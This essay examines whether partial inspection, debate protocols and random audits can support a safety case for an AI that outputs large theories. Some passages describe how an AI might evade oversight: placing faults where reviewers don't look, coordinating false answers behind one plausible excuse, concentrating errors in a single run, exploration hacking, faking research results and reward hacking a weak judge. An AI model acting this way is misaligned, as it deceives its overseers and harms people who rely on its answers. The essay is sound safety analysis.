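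Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and neither system knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 0.9, while maintaining that they cannot all be true. Alice picks one and states that 0.9 is too low. If the sub-claim is true, Alice gains 0.1, and if it is false, Alice loses 0.9. On average, Alice gains

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

so hiding the flaw brings no advantage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can find suitable probabilities in general with a limited amount of extra computation. The amount grows quickly with the number of sub-claims, however. Their bound contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q sub-claims, which is 64 for two and about a billion for ten. A layered summary designed for this kind of debate would need smaller groups and more levels.

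The protocol has another price. Bob can defeat a correct argument by doubting each of its parts slightly, so honest arguments win only if they are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a chance ε of being changed from its correct answer,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. To overturn the conclusion, a critic would have to discredit a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If the discredited studies are a random quarter, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being among them, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, discrediting any one of the 50 is enough, and ρ is 50. A conclusion that needs all ten of its sub-claims to be true has a ρ of 10.

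Stability affects how useful the protocol is more than how safe it is. If an argument is unstable, Bob can still win on average when it is false, but Alice may also lose when it is true. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob may either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses, or pick a sub-claim at random with suitable probabilities. In the drug example, suppose Alice claims that two thirds of the studies are favourable when at most half are, so the conclusion about the drug is false. At least a quarter of the studies she counts as favourable must then be misreported, so Bob has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a false sub-claim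 without knowing where the errors are. This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the earlier one holds only on average.

The chance of reaching a false statement over d levels is at least 1/ρ^d. With six levels and a ρ of 4, this bound is 1 in 4,096, and about 12,300 repetitions would give a 95 per cent chance of catching a false claim. With a ρ of 10, it is one in a million, no better than picking one of the theory's statements at random. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses only people's verdicts and no information about how they reach them. So when Bob cannot locate a fault, debate makes a large theory easier to check only if its conclusions rest on plenty of overlapping evidence.

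### Can judges pick the right side?

All of these protocols need a judge who gets the last step right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on questions about ten scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, saw an exchange and chose again. In the basic debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, and accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3 per cent before, 48.8 per cent after).

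The gain from debate is not very impressive, because guessing would have scored 50 per cent. The experimenters had deliberately included many people with false beliefs about the topic, so some of the rise could have come from people abandoning those beliefs and guessing. Combining several people's answers, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, which would still leave the judges wrong about a third of the time.

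Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges in the same study. When the researchers did not tell the models what to believe beforehand, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, although that drop was not statistically significant, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Discussion among several copies of one model did not help. Copies in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one. In groups of different models, the minority more often gave up wrong answers.

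*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its experiments on programming and logic puzzles, one model proposed an answer, another criticised it and a weaker model judged it. For three of five pairs of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than when it heard only from the proposer. Debate made no difference for the other two pairs. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of repeating it. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the first critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer could test with little effort whether both conditions hold before relying on a debate.

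Debate may be more valuable during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent. It reached 77.3 per cent when a program checked the answers instead. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing at length, whether or not the answer was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for a subtle objection.

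In all three experiments, the judge assessed one claim or answer short enough to read. None had debaters work down through layers of summaries, where choosing the wrong summary at any level leads to the wrong part of the theory. An overseer could test whether debate works in this setting by planting known faults in a large theory, then building the summaries and counting how often the debate leads a judge to a planted fault. Some of these faults should be exceptions the theory omits, since those are the hardest to find by opening summaries.

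## Which errors do all these checks miss?

Planting faults in a theory shows how well a method catches the kinds of faults somebody thought to plant. A real theory may contain other faults that spot-checks, queries, local explanations and layered summaries all miss. These checks miss them for different reasons, so more inspection of the same kind helps catch some of them but not others.

### Rare faults in one place

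Suppose a theory gives correct doses for a thousand drugs, except that its dose of one antibiotic for newborns is ten times the safe amount. A random sample of its statements will almost certainly omit this one, and a summary probably will too. A local explanation will include it only if somebody asks about that antibiotic for a newborn.

Any pharmacist who read the statement would see the mistake, so the only difficulty is finding the statement. The overseer can guess where a single error would do the most harm and have people read those parts in full. If the theory has 200 statements about doses for newborns, one reviewer can read them all in two days.

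### Errors of combination

Two fragments can also each be correct but produce an error when combined. Suppose one fragment gives a drug's clearance as 5, in a part of the theory that measures rates per hour. A second fragment, in a part that measures rates per minute, divides the infusion rate by the clearance to predict the steady level in the blood. One reviewer looks up the drug and confirms that its clearance is 5 litres an hour. Another confirms the formula, which is correct as long as both rates use the same units.

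Now a patient receives 1,000 mg an hour, or about 16.7 mg a minute. The theory takes the 5 from the first fragment, treats it as litres a minute and predicts

16.7 / 5 ≈ 3.3 mg per litre

The correct level is 1,000 / 5 = 200 mg per litre, so the prediction is sixty times too low. If the safe limit is 50 mg per litre, the patient appears to be far below it but is actually at four times the limit.

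Reading more carefully would not have helped either reviewer, because neither fragment contains a mistake. The chance that a random sample of 3,000 statements from a million includes both fragments is only about nine in a million, and someone would still have to compare their units.

The overseer could expose the error by asking how much of the drug the body removes in an hour. At a steady level, the body removes the drug as fast as the pump delivers it. But a level of 3.3 and a clearance of 5 litres an hour give a removal of about 17 mg, while the pump delivers 1,000 mg. This mismatch reveals an error even if nobody knows the true level. The overseer could also ask how many litres of blood the body clears of the drug in one minute. The first fragment implies 0.083 and the second uses 5, which is roughly all the blood that the heart pumps in a minute at rest. A single blood test would also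 expose the error.

A program could prevent this error by attaching a unit to every number and rejecting any step that combines numbers with different units. It would not catch a fragment that used another fragment's daily average as the peak level, since both are in milligrams per litre.

### The loss of Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter, which left Earth in December 1998 to study Martian weather, because of a mismatch of units. On the way, the spacecraft often fired small thrusters to remove the momentum that built up in its flywheels, and each firing changed its path slightly. A program on the ground calculated the size of each push, and navigators used the results to work out the spacecraft's path. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) found that the program gave its results in pound-seconds, while the navigation software read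 them as newton-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the software underestimated each push by that factor.

The navigators had aimed for the spacecraft to pass 226 km above Mars. Estimates after the loss put its closest approach at 57 km, below the 80 km minimum for survival.

This was only partly an error of combination, because anyone who compared the program's output with the written specification, which required metric units, could have found the fault. But the calculation itself was sound, and so was the software that used it. The spacecraft did the same calculation on board, in the right units, and sent the results to Earth. NASA concluded that an early comparison of these results with the tracking data "might have uncovered the units problem", but the navigators did not know until long after launch that the spacecraft was sending them. The investigators found no sign that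 anyone had tested the ground software from end to end.

In April 1999, within a week of starting to use the program's files, the navigators could see that the data underestimated the effect of the thrusters. But they could measure the spacecraft's speed only along the line to Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to it. As the spacecraft approached Mars, one method of calculation consistently put its path closer to the planet than the others did, and nobody resolved the difference. In NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009), Tom Gavin of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory blames "the failure of us to look at it end-to-end and find it". An overseer who compares a theory's answers therefore also needs somebody whose job is to explain every mismatch.

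### Omissions

A sample of a theory's statements cannot include one that the theory leaves out. The best-documented case of specialists missing a gap comes from group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. For example, a cube has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same, and together they form a group. Simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists them all, in three families and 26 exceptions. Scientific American (2015) puts the proof at 10,000 to 15,000 pages by more than 100 authors, and says it is so long partly because it must show that the list is complete.

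According to Habgood-Coote and Tanswell's *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, Daniel Gorenstein, who came closest to managing the project, announced that the proof had been complete since February 1981. But one of its main cases, the quasithin groups, had a gap. Geoff Mason had announced a classification of these groups in about 1980 and written a manuscript of about 800 pages, but he never published it. Aschbacher recalls in *Quasithin Groups* (1998) that a few people received the manuscript slowly, one section at a time. Mathematicians did not realise until the 1990s that it was incomplete.

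Specialists could miss the gap because most needed only Mason's conclusion. An expert on another case could check every line of that case without finding the gap. People did not always read the other parts closely either. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell quote a reviewer of a different 260-page paper who admitted to not having read or followed all the details. Gorenstein argued that so many people had worked on simple groups, from such different perspectives, that every significant configuration must have come up often and "could not have been overlooked". John Thompson, another leader in the field, was asked to imagine that the list lacked one group, and replied that there was "no chance" of ever finding it.

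Mathematicians seem to have found the gap as they tried to finish and use Mason's work. Aschbacher wrote a continuation that began where the manuscript stopped and assumed the results it claimed. He reported that lemmas appeared to be missing even from the part the manuscript covered. Gorenstein and two colleagues had meanwhile started to write out the whole proof in one place. An article by Aschbacher, which MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* reproduces in part, says that proofs of some "well-known" results did not appear anywhere in the literature. Mathematicians found other gaps over the same twenty years and closed most of them quickly.

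Aschbacher and Stephen Smith spent seven years on the quasithin case and published their proof in 2004. Ronan reports in *The Classification* that it filled 1,200 pages and turned up no new groups. Plus Magazine quotes Aschbacher as writing that "(for the moment)" the classification could count as a theorem. The list of groups was already correct, and only part of the proof was missing. A missing pathway in a theory of drug clearance is a worse error, because it makes the theory's predictions wrong.

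When a theory omits something because of a faulty argument that it cannot exist, reviewers can at least read that argument. Ronan quotes the mathematician John Conway, who wrote in 1980 that people had constructed quite a large number of groups after somebody had "proved them impossible". Conway and David Wales had such an argument against the Rudvalis group. They condensed it to one side of a sheet of paper and studied it for several days without finding the mistake. They were sure that the group existed, so they put the argument aside and constructed the group another way. Conway worried that a similar mistake might have ruled out a group that nobody was convinced existed. Even experts, then, can miss an error in a one-page argument that they have good reason to think is wrong.

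Independent work on the same question gives some protection. Solomon's (2018) *Afterword to the Article “A Brief History of the Classification”* describes projects that would together provide a substantially different second treatment of most of the proof. For an empirical theory, the overseer can compare a measured total with the sum of the parts in the theory. If the theory's twelve pathways together clear 4.2 litres an hour and the body clears 5, something else clears the other 0.8. The measurements have to come from the right patients, because a pathway that matters only in kidney disease may make no visible difference in anyone else.

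### Premises that reviewers share

For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium was a major cause. A theory learned from the earlier literature would have named stress and acid as the causes, and the specialists who reviewed it would have agreed. They would have found nothing wrong with the fragment, the explanations or the summaries. AI reviewers trained on the same literature would probably have done no better. Asking whether antibiotics cure ulcers could have exposed the mistake, but only if somebody had then run the trial.

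A shared premise also increased the navigation error caused by the units on Mars Climate Orbiter. The navigators assumed that the orbiter closely resembled an earlier spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor, which had symmetrical solar panels. The orbiter's panels were asymmetrical, so sunlight built up momentum faster and the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Each firing added to the error. NASA found that the assumption had also apparently led the navigators to learn too little about the orbiter.

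### Terms that change meaning

One fragment may describe an 85-year-old's kidneys as normal, meaning normal for that age. Another may state that patients with normal kidneys can take the full dose of a drug, meaning kidneys that filter at least 90 millilitres a minute. Each statement is true in its own sense of "normal", but together they imply that somebody whose kidneys might filter only 50 can take the full dose. A search for contradictions will miss this error because both fragments use the same word. The overseer can expose it by replacing the word with a number and asking whether a patient whose kidneys filter 50 millilitres a minute can take the full dose.

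The project to rewrite the classification proof had a similar problem. As Solomon explains in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, the original plan defined groups of "small even type" slightly more broadly than Aschbacher and Smith later did. The planners had expected the work on quasithin groups to cover the extra cases, but Aschbacher and Smith kept to the narrower problem, so the rewritten proof still had to deal with those cases in 2018. Mathematicians could see this gap because both definitions were exact enough to compare, but many terms in a theory written in ordinary language would have no exact definition.

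### Faults where nobody looks

Choosing theories by their review results can leave faults where reviewers won't find them, even if nobody intends this. Suppose developers produce a hundred theories, ask experts to review each one's claims about heart disease, and keep the theory with the fewest reported faults. That theory will probably be unusually good on heart disease, but it may be no better than average on anything else. If the developers repeat this many times, or train the AI on the reviewers' verdicts, the remaining faults will increasingly be in parts that reviewers do not read or of kinds they do not notice. An AI trying to hide something might produce the same result deliberately if it could predict what people would inspect.

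If reviewers draw a random sample of the theory after it is fixed, an error is equally likely to be checked wherever it appears. Developers can also keep one inspection method out of training and selection, so that the theory has not been optimized to pass it.

### Can a plausible chain end in a harmful answer?

Bengio and colleagues argue that Scientist AI's training penalises some of these errors because it penalises inconsistent probabilities. They conclude that a falsely reassuring answer built from the Explainer's statements cannot be plausible at each step and yet harmful in its conclusion without a worse score in training.

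Suppose a certain harm requires ten events in a row, and the posterior probability of each, given the earlier ones, is 0.9. The probability of harm is then

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

If the system showed these ten probabilities but gave the chance of harm as 0.12, anyone could multiply them and find the mismatch. To reach 0.12 without a mismatch, it would have to lower the probabilities of the steps, for instance to 0.81 each, since 0.81^10 ≈ 0.12.

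Few reviewers would object to 0.81 where the evidence supports 0.9. A ten-step chain can therefore look plausible to a person at every step and still understate the harm by about two thirds. LawZero is right that this raises the training loss, because every step now differs from the posterior, but the increase may be very small. If training added up the squared differences, the ten steps would add 10 × 0.09² = 0.081 to the loss on this question. If the question carried a millionth of the total weight in training, the overall loss would rise by less than one ten-millionth.

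The training penalty grows when the same bias affects many questions, so LawZero's argument is stronger against a widespread pattern of low estimates than against a rare fault in one place. The argument also applies to faults in parts of the theory that reviewers seldom read, because the penalty does not require anyone to read the theory, as long as training includes questions about those parts.

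The argument only partly covers errors of combination. A chain that includes "the clearance is 5" can be consistent if the Predictor treats the number as per hour in one step and per minute in the next. Training would penalise this if the data included measured blood levels, or if another chain, such as one about the amount of drug removed each hour, led to a different answer. Bengio and colleagues also expect the preference for shorter explanations to discourage hidden second meanings. This is a good argument for words like "poisonous" that appear in many contexts, but it is weaker for terms that appear in only a few fragments.

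The argument does not cover gaps in the data, as LawZero accepts, so a harmful answer that comes from an omission or a shared premise can receive no penalty. If nothing in the data points to the thirteenth pathway, every step of an answer that omits it can match the posterior, and a system that gave the correct warning would score worse. The same is true of a false theory of ulcers if nothing in the data contradicts it.

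### Errors and methods compared

The table begins with common faults in single fragments, which spot-checks are good at finding, for comparison with the six kinds of error above.

| Error | Spot-check | Query | Local explanation | Layered summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common faults in single fragments | Likely caught | Caught if the faults affect answers that people can check | Caught if the answer uses a faulty fragment | Caught if the summaries keep a sign of them |
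| Rare fault in one place | Missed | Caught if somebody asks about that case | Caught if somebody asks about that case | Caught if every layer keeps a sign of it |
| Error of combination | Missed | Likely caught if large | Caught if the derivation gives units and definitions | Caught if both fragments are in the same group |
| Omission | Missed | Caught if measurements depend on the missing cause | Caught if the derivation has to state that nothing is missing | Caught if a whole topic is missing |
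| Shared premise | Missed | Caught if somebody tests a prediction that depends on it | Missed | Missed |
| Term that changes meaning | Missed | Caught if the question replaces the term with its definition | Caught if the derivation gives both definitions | Missed |
| Fault where nobody looks | Caught if the draw is random and such faults are common | Caught if the system cannot predict the questions | Missed | Caught if an independent system writes the summaries |

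Queries are good at catching large errors of combination because these errors make many predictions wrong at once. If a drug's clearance is off by a factor of sixty, the error affects every predicted level of that drug, so almost any comparison with a patient's blood test will reveal it. A small error, such as confusing an average with a peak, could be mistaken for ordinary variation between patients.

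Layered summaries can reveal a large omission because they show how the whole theory fits together. A pharmacologist who reads a summary of how drugs leave the body will notice if it never mentions the kidneys, but will probably not notice that a list of twelve minor pathways is missing a thirteenth. Layered summaries are bad at revealing that a term has changed meaning, because they tend to repeat the term and drop the definitions that would show the difference.

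Local explanations miss faults where nobody looks because people usually ask for an explanation of an answer that already interests them.

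## How much of a safety case can partial inspection carry?

How much a safety case can rely on inspection depends on how rare failures have to be and how many errors it takes to cause harm. Someone who uses an AI to choose films can put up with one bad answer in a hundred. For critical equipment in airliners, the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. An AI that answered a million questions a day and failed once in a billion answers would fail about every three years.

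### What failure-free trials can show

An overseer whose only evidence is trials would need about three billion independent trials without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that failures are rarer than one in a billion uses (by the rule of three). In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long such testing would take for flight software. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, its average time to failure is about ten billion hours. Observing a single failure would therefore take, on average, over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

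They allow an exception for systems that rarely receive an input in use but that testers can run quickly. If a system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the million years would shrink to 16 days. This exception doesn't help much with an AI that outputs theories, because somebody has to judge whether each answer is right. At 1,000 answers a second, the AI could get through three billion test questions in 35 days, but a reviewer who judged 100 answers a day would need 120,000 years.

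Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that faster computers had made very long tests feasible. The doubt was now about whatever checks the answers. An AI judge would be fast enough, but if it shared a mistake with the system under test, three billion successful trials would not reveal it.

In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what an observer should expect after a system has run for a time t₀ without failing. If the observer starts with no opinion about its reliability, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

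t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So after 1,000 hours without failure, a system has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. A developer's good record also gives limited assurance. If a method has produced ten safe systems out of ten and nothing else is known, a similar calculation gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of being safe. The observer needs strong evidence from another source to be much more confident than this.

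### Adding inspection to the trials

Inspection could supply some of that evidence. But ordinary Bayesian calculations need a complete prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them specify only the beliefs they can defend. In an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), an assessor is 80 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. The method then uses the least favourable of all the priors that fit this belief.

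Salako and Muhammad (2025) give general formulas in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. In the simplest case, the assessor says only that the system has a probability p of containing no faults, and that if it does have faults, its failure rate could be anything. After any number of failure-free trials, the chance of getting through the same number again without a failure is then at least

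2√p / (1 + √p)

This is 83 per cent if p is 0.5 and 97 per cent if p is 0.9. If p is zero, the formula gives no guarantee.

Suppose experts think there is an even chance that one part of a theory contains a fault. A reviewer who has a 30 per cent chance of detecting such a fault reads the whole part and finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the part has no fault rises from 50 to 59 per cent, and the guaranteed chance of success rises from 83 to 87 per cent. If three such reviewers, who miss faults independently, all find nothing, these probabilities rise to 74 and 93 per cent.

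This works only for parts short enough to read in full. A clean random sample gives an assessor almost no reason to believe that the whole theory is free of faults.

The method has other conditions:

- The trials must resemble actual use, and they must be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if they may be correlated, a long run of successes can eventually lower a conservative assessor's confidence.
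- The trials must be long compared with the future use. If the system will run for a thousand times as long as the trials did, the guarantee falls almost to p, because the least favourable case is a fault too rare for the trials to expose.
- The trials must contain no failures. A single failure reduces the guarantee to zero, unless the assessor can also justify a limit on how high the failure rate might be.

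Cautious assumptions also require much more testing. In one of Salako and Muhammad's calculations, an assessor who treats all failure rates as equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free trials to be 99 per cent confident that the next 46 uses will also be failure-free. With a conservative prior, the assessor needs 46,861.

### Four claims

A safety case for an AI that outputs theories has to establish at least that the theory is accurate where people rely on it, that the answers follow from the theory, that the explanations are faithful, and that the system is not deceiving people in a coordinated way. If each of these four claims has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20 per cent.

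Inspection supports the safety case's claim about accuracy more than its other claims. Reviewers can read the most important parts of the theory in full and sample the rest, but a sample of practical size can only support a claim that faults are as rare as about one in a thousand statements, not one in a billion. Reviewers also need measurements, because reading will not reveal a cause that the theory omits or correct a mistaken belief that they all share.

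Determining whether an answer follows from the theory is easiest when a program can check the derivation. When a neural network produces answers directly, exact calculations on small fragments of the theory give only weak evidence about its answers to questions that draw on thousands of statements.

A reviewer can check whether the reasons stated in an explanation affect the answer. If 300 randomly chosen explanations all pass, probably fewer than about 1 per cent of all the system's explanations would fail. But an explanation can pass while leaving out another reason that mattered just as much.

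Inspection contributes least to the claim about deception, because a false statement looks the same whether it is an honest mistake or part of a plan. Tests of whether a model could deceive people have so far been of limited help. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses an argument from Google DeepMind that a model lacks the stealth and situational awareness it would need to deceive people. An analysis of the evidence found that tests on stand-in tasks only weakly confirmed the stronger versions of these claims about actual use.

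### Harm that takes many false answers

An overseer does not have to recognise a plan to interrupt one. Suppose a certain harm requires 50 false answers among 1,000,000 safety queries, each understating a danger. If an auditor checks a random share a of the answers and has a detection rate of d, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − a × d)^50

| False answers needed for harm | 1% audited, d = 1 | 5% audited, d = 1 | 5% audited, d = 0.3 |
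|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 50 | 40% | 92% | 53% |
| 500 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Auditing 5 per cent means checking 50,000 answers, which would take one reviewer two years. With a detection rate of 0.3, raising the chance from 53 to 95 per cent would mean checking about 194,000 answers.

These figures assume that noticing one false answer is independent of noticing another. But coordinated answers might all rest on the same plausible excuse, so a reviewer who accepts it once would accept it every time. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the reviewers see through the excuse, auditing 5 per cent catches the plan only about 28 per cent of the time.

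The reviewers also have to recognise that some of the errors they find are part of a plan. If one answer in a thousand is wrong for ordinary reasons, the 50,000 audited answers will contain about 50 honest mistakes and two or three errors that belong to the plan. Correcting each error separately would leave the rest of the plan in place. Somebody has to look at the errors together and check, for example, whether too many of them understate the same danger.

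Timing also matters. If the 50 answers arrive over ten months and each audit takes a month, nearly all of them are open to inspection before the harm occurs. If they all arrive on one day, the audit can only explain the harm after it has occurred.

Random audits offer little protection when a single false answer is enough to cause a failure. Even a reviewer who read all one million answers would have only a 30 per cent chance of noticing it. A 95 per cent chance would require nine independent reviewers, each reading every answer.

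### What an audit shows about training

A clean audit provides evidence about the audited Predictor. It provides almost no evidence about the two factors in LawZero's theorem, because R_shell describes the random networks from which training starts, and C_bad describes how much training can increase the share of dangerous networks.

The audit can still be valuable. Suppose the overseer initially thinks this Predictor has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the audit would expose a dangerous Predictor 92 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.08 per cent. With a detection rate of only 53 per cent, it lowers the chance to about 0.5 per cent. If researchers could show that R_shell and C_bad are small, the theorem would provide a lower starting figure, which a clean audit would reduce further.

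To learn about the training process, developers would have to repeat it from many random starting points and audit each result. If 100 Predictors all passed an audit that exposes 92 per cent of dangerous ones, the overseer could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that training produces a dangerous Predictor less than about 3.3 per cent of the time. This puts an upper bound on the overall risk without estimating either factor separately. Showing in the same way that the rate is below one in a million would take more than three million training runs.

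### A safety case that expects errors

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to the errors that oversight misses. It considers a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper. Staff then reset the datacentre.

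The safety case makes four main claims. Training has taught the agent to play a debate game about as well as possible. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases. Continued training during use keeps that share below a limit, ε. Finally, the agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

Debate is a form of partial inspection, because the judge follows only one path through the possible arguments. The safety case rests on the assumptions that following one path usually gives the same verdict as examining every path, and that examining every path would usually lead to the truth. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a false argument might survive even a full examination if the same term has different definitions in different sub-claims.

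Nobody can tell in advance where the human judgements used in training go wrong. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that each remaining error does as much harm as it can and may be part of a coordinated plan. Safety then depends on Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could cause unacceptable harm. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in each run, its error rate ε is 0.1 per cent and Z is 50. The agent would make ten errors in an average run, far fewer than the 50 needed to cause unacceptable harm.

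Limiting the average error rate is not enough, however. An agent that made 50 errors in one run out of five and none in the others would have the same average as one that made 10 in every run, but it could cause the harm in the run with 50. The safety case therefore needs a limit on errors within each run, or evidence that the agent cannot concentrate its errors in one run. Resetting the datacentre helps because it makes coordination between runs harder.

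LawZero argues that coordinated errors are unlikely, whereas Buhl and colleagues assume that they happen and try to limit the damage. Their assumption is safer for an overseer who can restrict what the system does. It is harder to use for an AI that outputs theories, because doctors and engineers all over the world act on its answers and cannot undo the consequences.

Buhl and colleagues state that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". One major gap is that nobody knows how to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying some good arguments so that training will not reinforce them. They also accept that the case fails when a few errors could be catastrophic. They hope that people may be less likely to misjudge the most serious errors, but their main calculation does not rely on this.

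*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases more generally for tending to justify a finished system at release. In older safety-critical industries, engineers use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The criticism predates LawZero's July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, and applies to it only in part because their argument shapes the design from the start. But they leave open whether their guarantee holds when several Predictors interact.

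### Reducing what people must read

Developers can make inspection easier by restricting a theory's use to subjects on which people have inspected it. For example, if experts have read everything the theory contains about doses for adults, the system can refuse questions about doses for children. However, the theory may then be least available on the subjects people know the least about, where it would help most. The system also has to recognise which questions fall outside the permitted subjects.

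Even within a subject, the mix of cases can change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers self-driving cars that have proved safe in autumn and winter and must now drive the same roads in spring and summer. Before relying on the old evidence, an assessor has to state how confident they are that the new conditions are no more dangerous. A hospital that began to treat older patients would face the same question.

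Developers can also expand use in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", which limits early risk while evidence of safe operation builds up. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has succeeded 10,000 times has about a 1 per cent chance of failing in its next 100 uses, but a 50 per cent chance of failing in its next 10,000. Small stages let people stop after the first failure, so they help only if that failure is not catastrophic.

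For high-stakes answers, the overseer could require a short derivation that people and programs can check. The size of the theory would then hardly matter for each answer, but the system would have to withhold many correct answers. As Buhl and colleagues note, some knowledge may come from experience with many examples and be hard to defend step by step. The premises would also be uncertain, and few statements about medicine are certain enough to support a guarantee of at most one false answer in a million.

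Another approach is to model only what the safety question needs. Suppose a hospital wants to keep a drug's steady level below 50 mg per litre. An infusion of 50 mg an hour will do this if every patient clears the drug from more than 1 litre of blood an hour. The hospital can therefore measure this clearance rate instead of relying on a complete theory of how the body removes the drug. The measurement covers every pathway, including any that the theory omits.

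The drawback of such a cautious dose is that a typical patient, who clears 5 litres an hour, would have a level of only 10 mg per litre, which might be too low to treat the illness. Somebody also has to establish that no patient clears less than the assumed minimum, and that the only danger comes from the drug itself, not from anything the body makes from it.

Finally, the system can withhold answers when it is uncertain. This does not prevent confident mistakes, and a doctor who gets no answer in an emergency may be worse off. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and say that cases where it is not need a separate analysis.

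Withholding enough answers to keep the total risk low could also make the system much less useful. Suppose the designers allow the odds of harm to double over 1,000 answers. If the increases in log-odds add up and each answer gets an equal share of the total increase, each can raise the odds by at most about 0.07 per cent. Many useful answers about dangerous subjects would probably raise them by more.

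### Are these measures enough?

People who think partial inspection can support a safety case can point out that safety cases have never required anyone to understand a whole system. Bell's telephone switches in the United States contained complex software and reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. Littlewood and Strigini replied in 2011 that they had set no fixed limits on what anyone can demonstrate, though other writers often cite them for such limits. The limits depend on the system and the evidence, and engineers can choose designs that make evidence easier to collect. The required standard also depends on the alternative. A moderately reliable surgical robot might reduce the risk where human surgeons often fail.

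The opposing view is that a model good enough to rely on is too complex for anyone to vouch for. A theory needs many mechanisms to predict accurately in unfamiliar situations, and each one adds to what people must check. Simplifying the theory may remove the mechanism that matters. Engineers can make a bridge stronger than it needs to be, but Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that software usually has no equivalent safety margin, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than under excessive load. A large theory could fail in the same way. Even describing the harm is difficult. Bengio and colleagues concede that a description that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

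Which view is right depends on whether a short model can put a limit on the harm. A short model can do this for the infusion, so the measures above could support a strong safety case without anyone reading the rest of the theory. But whether publishing a biological discovery would help somebody make a weapon, for example, depends on what thousands of readers know, want and can do, and no short list of quantities puts a limit on that. Inspection may still give people good reasons to withhold the discovery, but if a single mistake could be catastrophic, a clean inspection would not be enough to justify publishing it.
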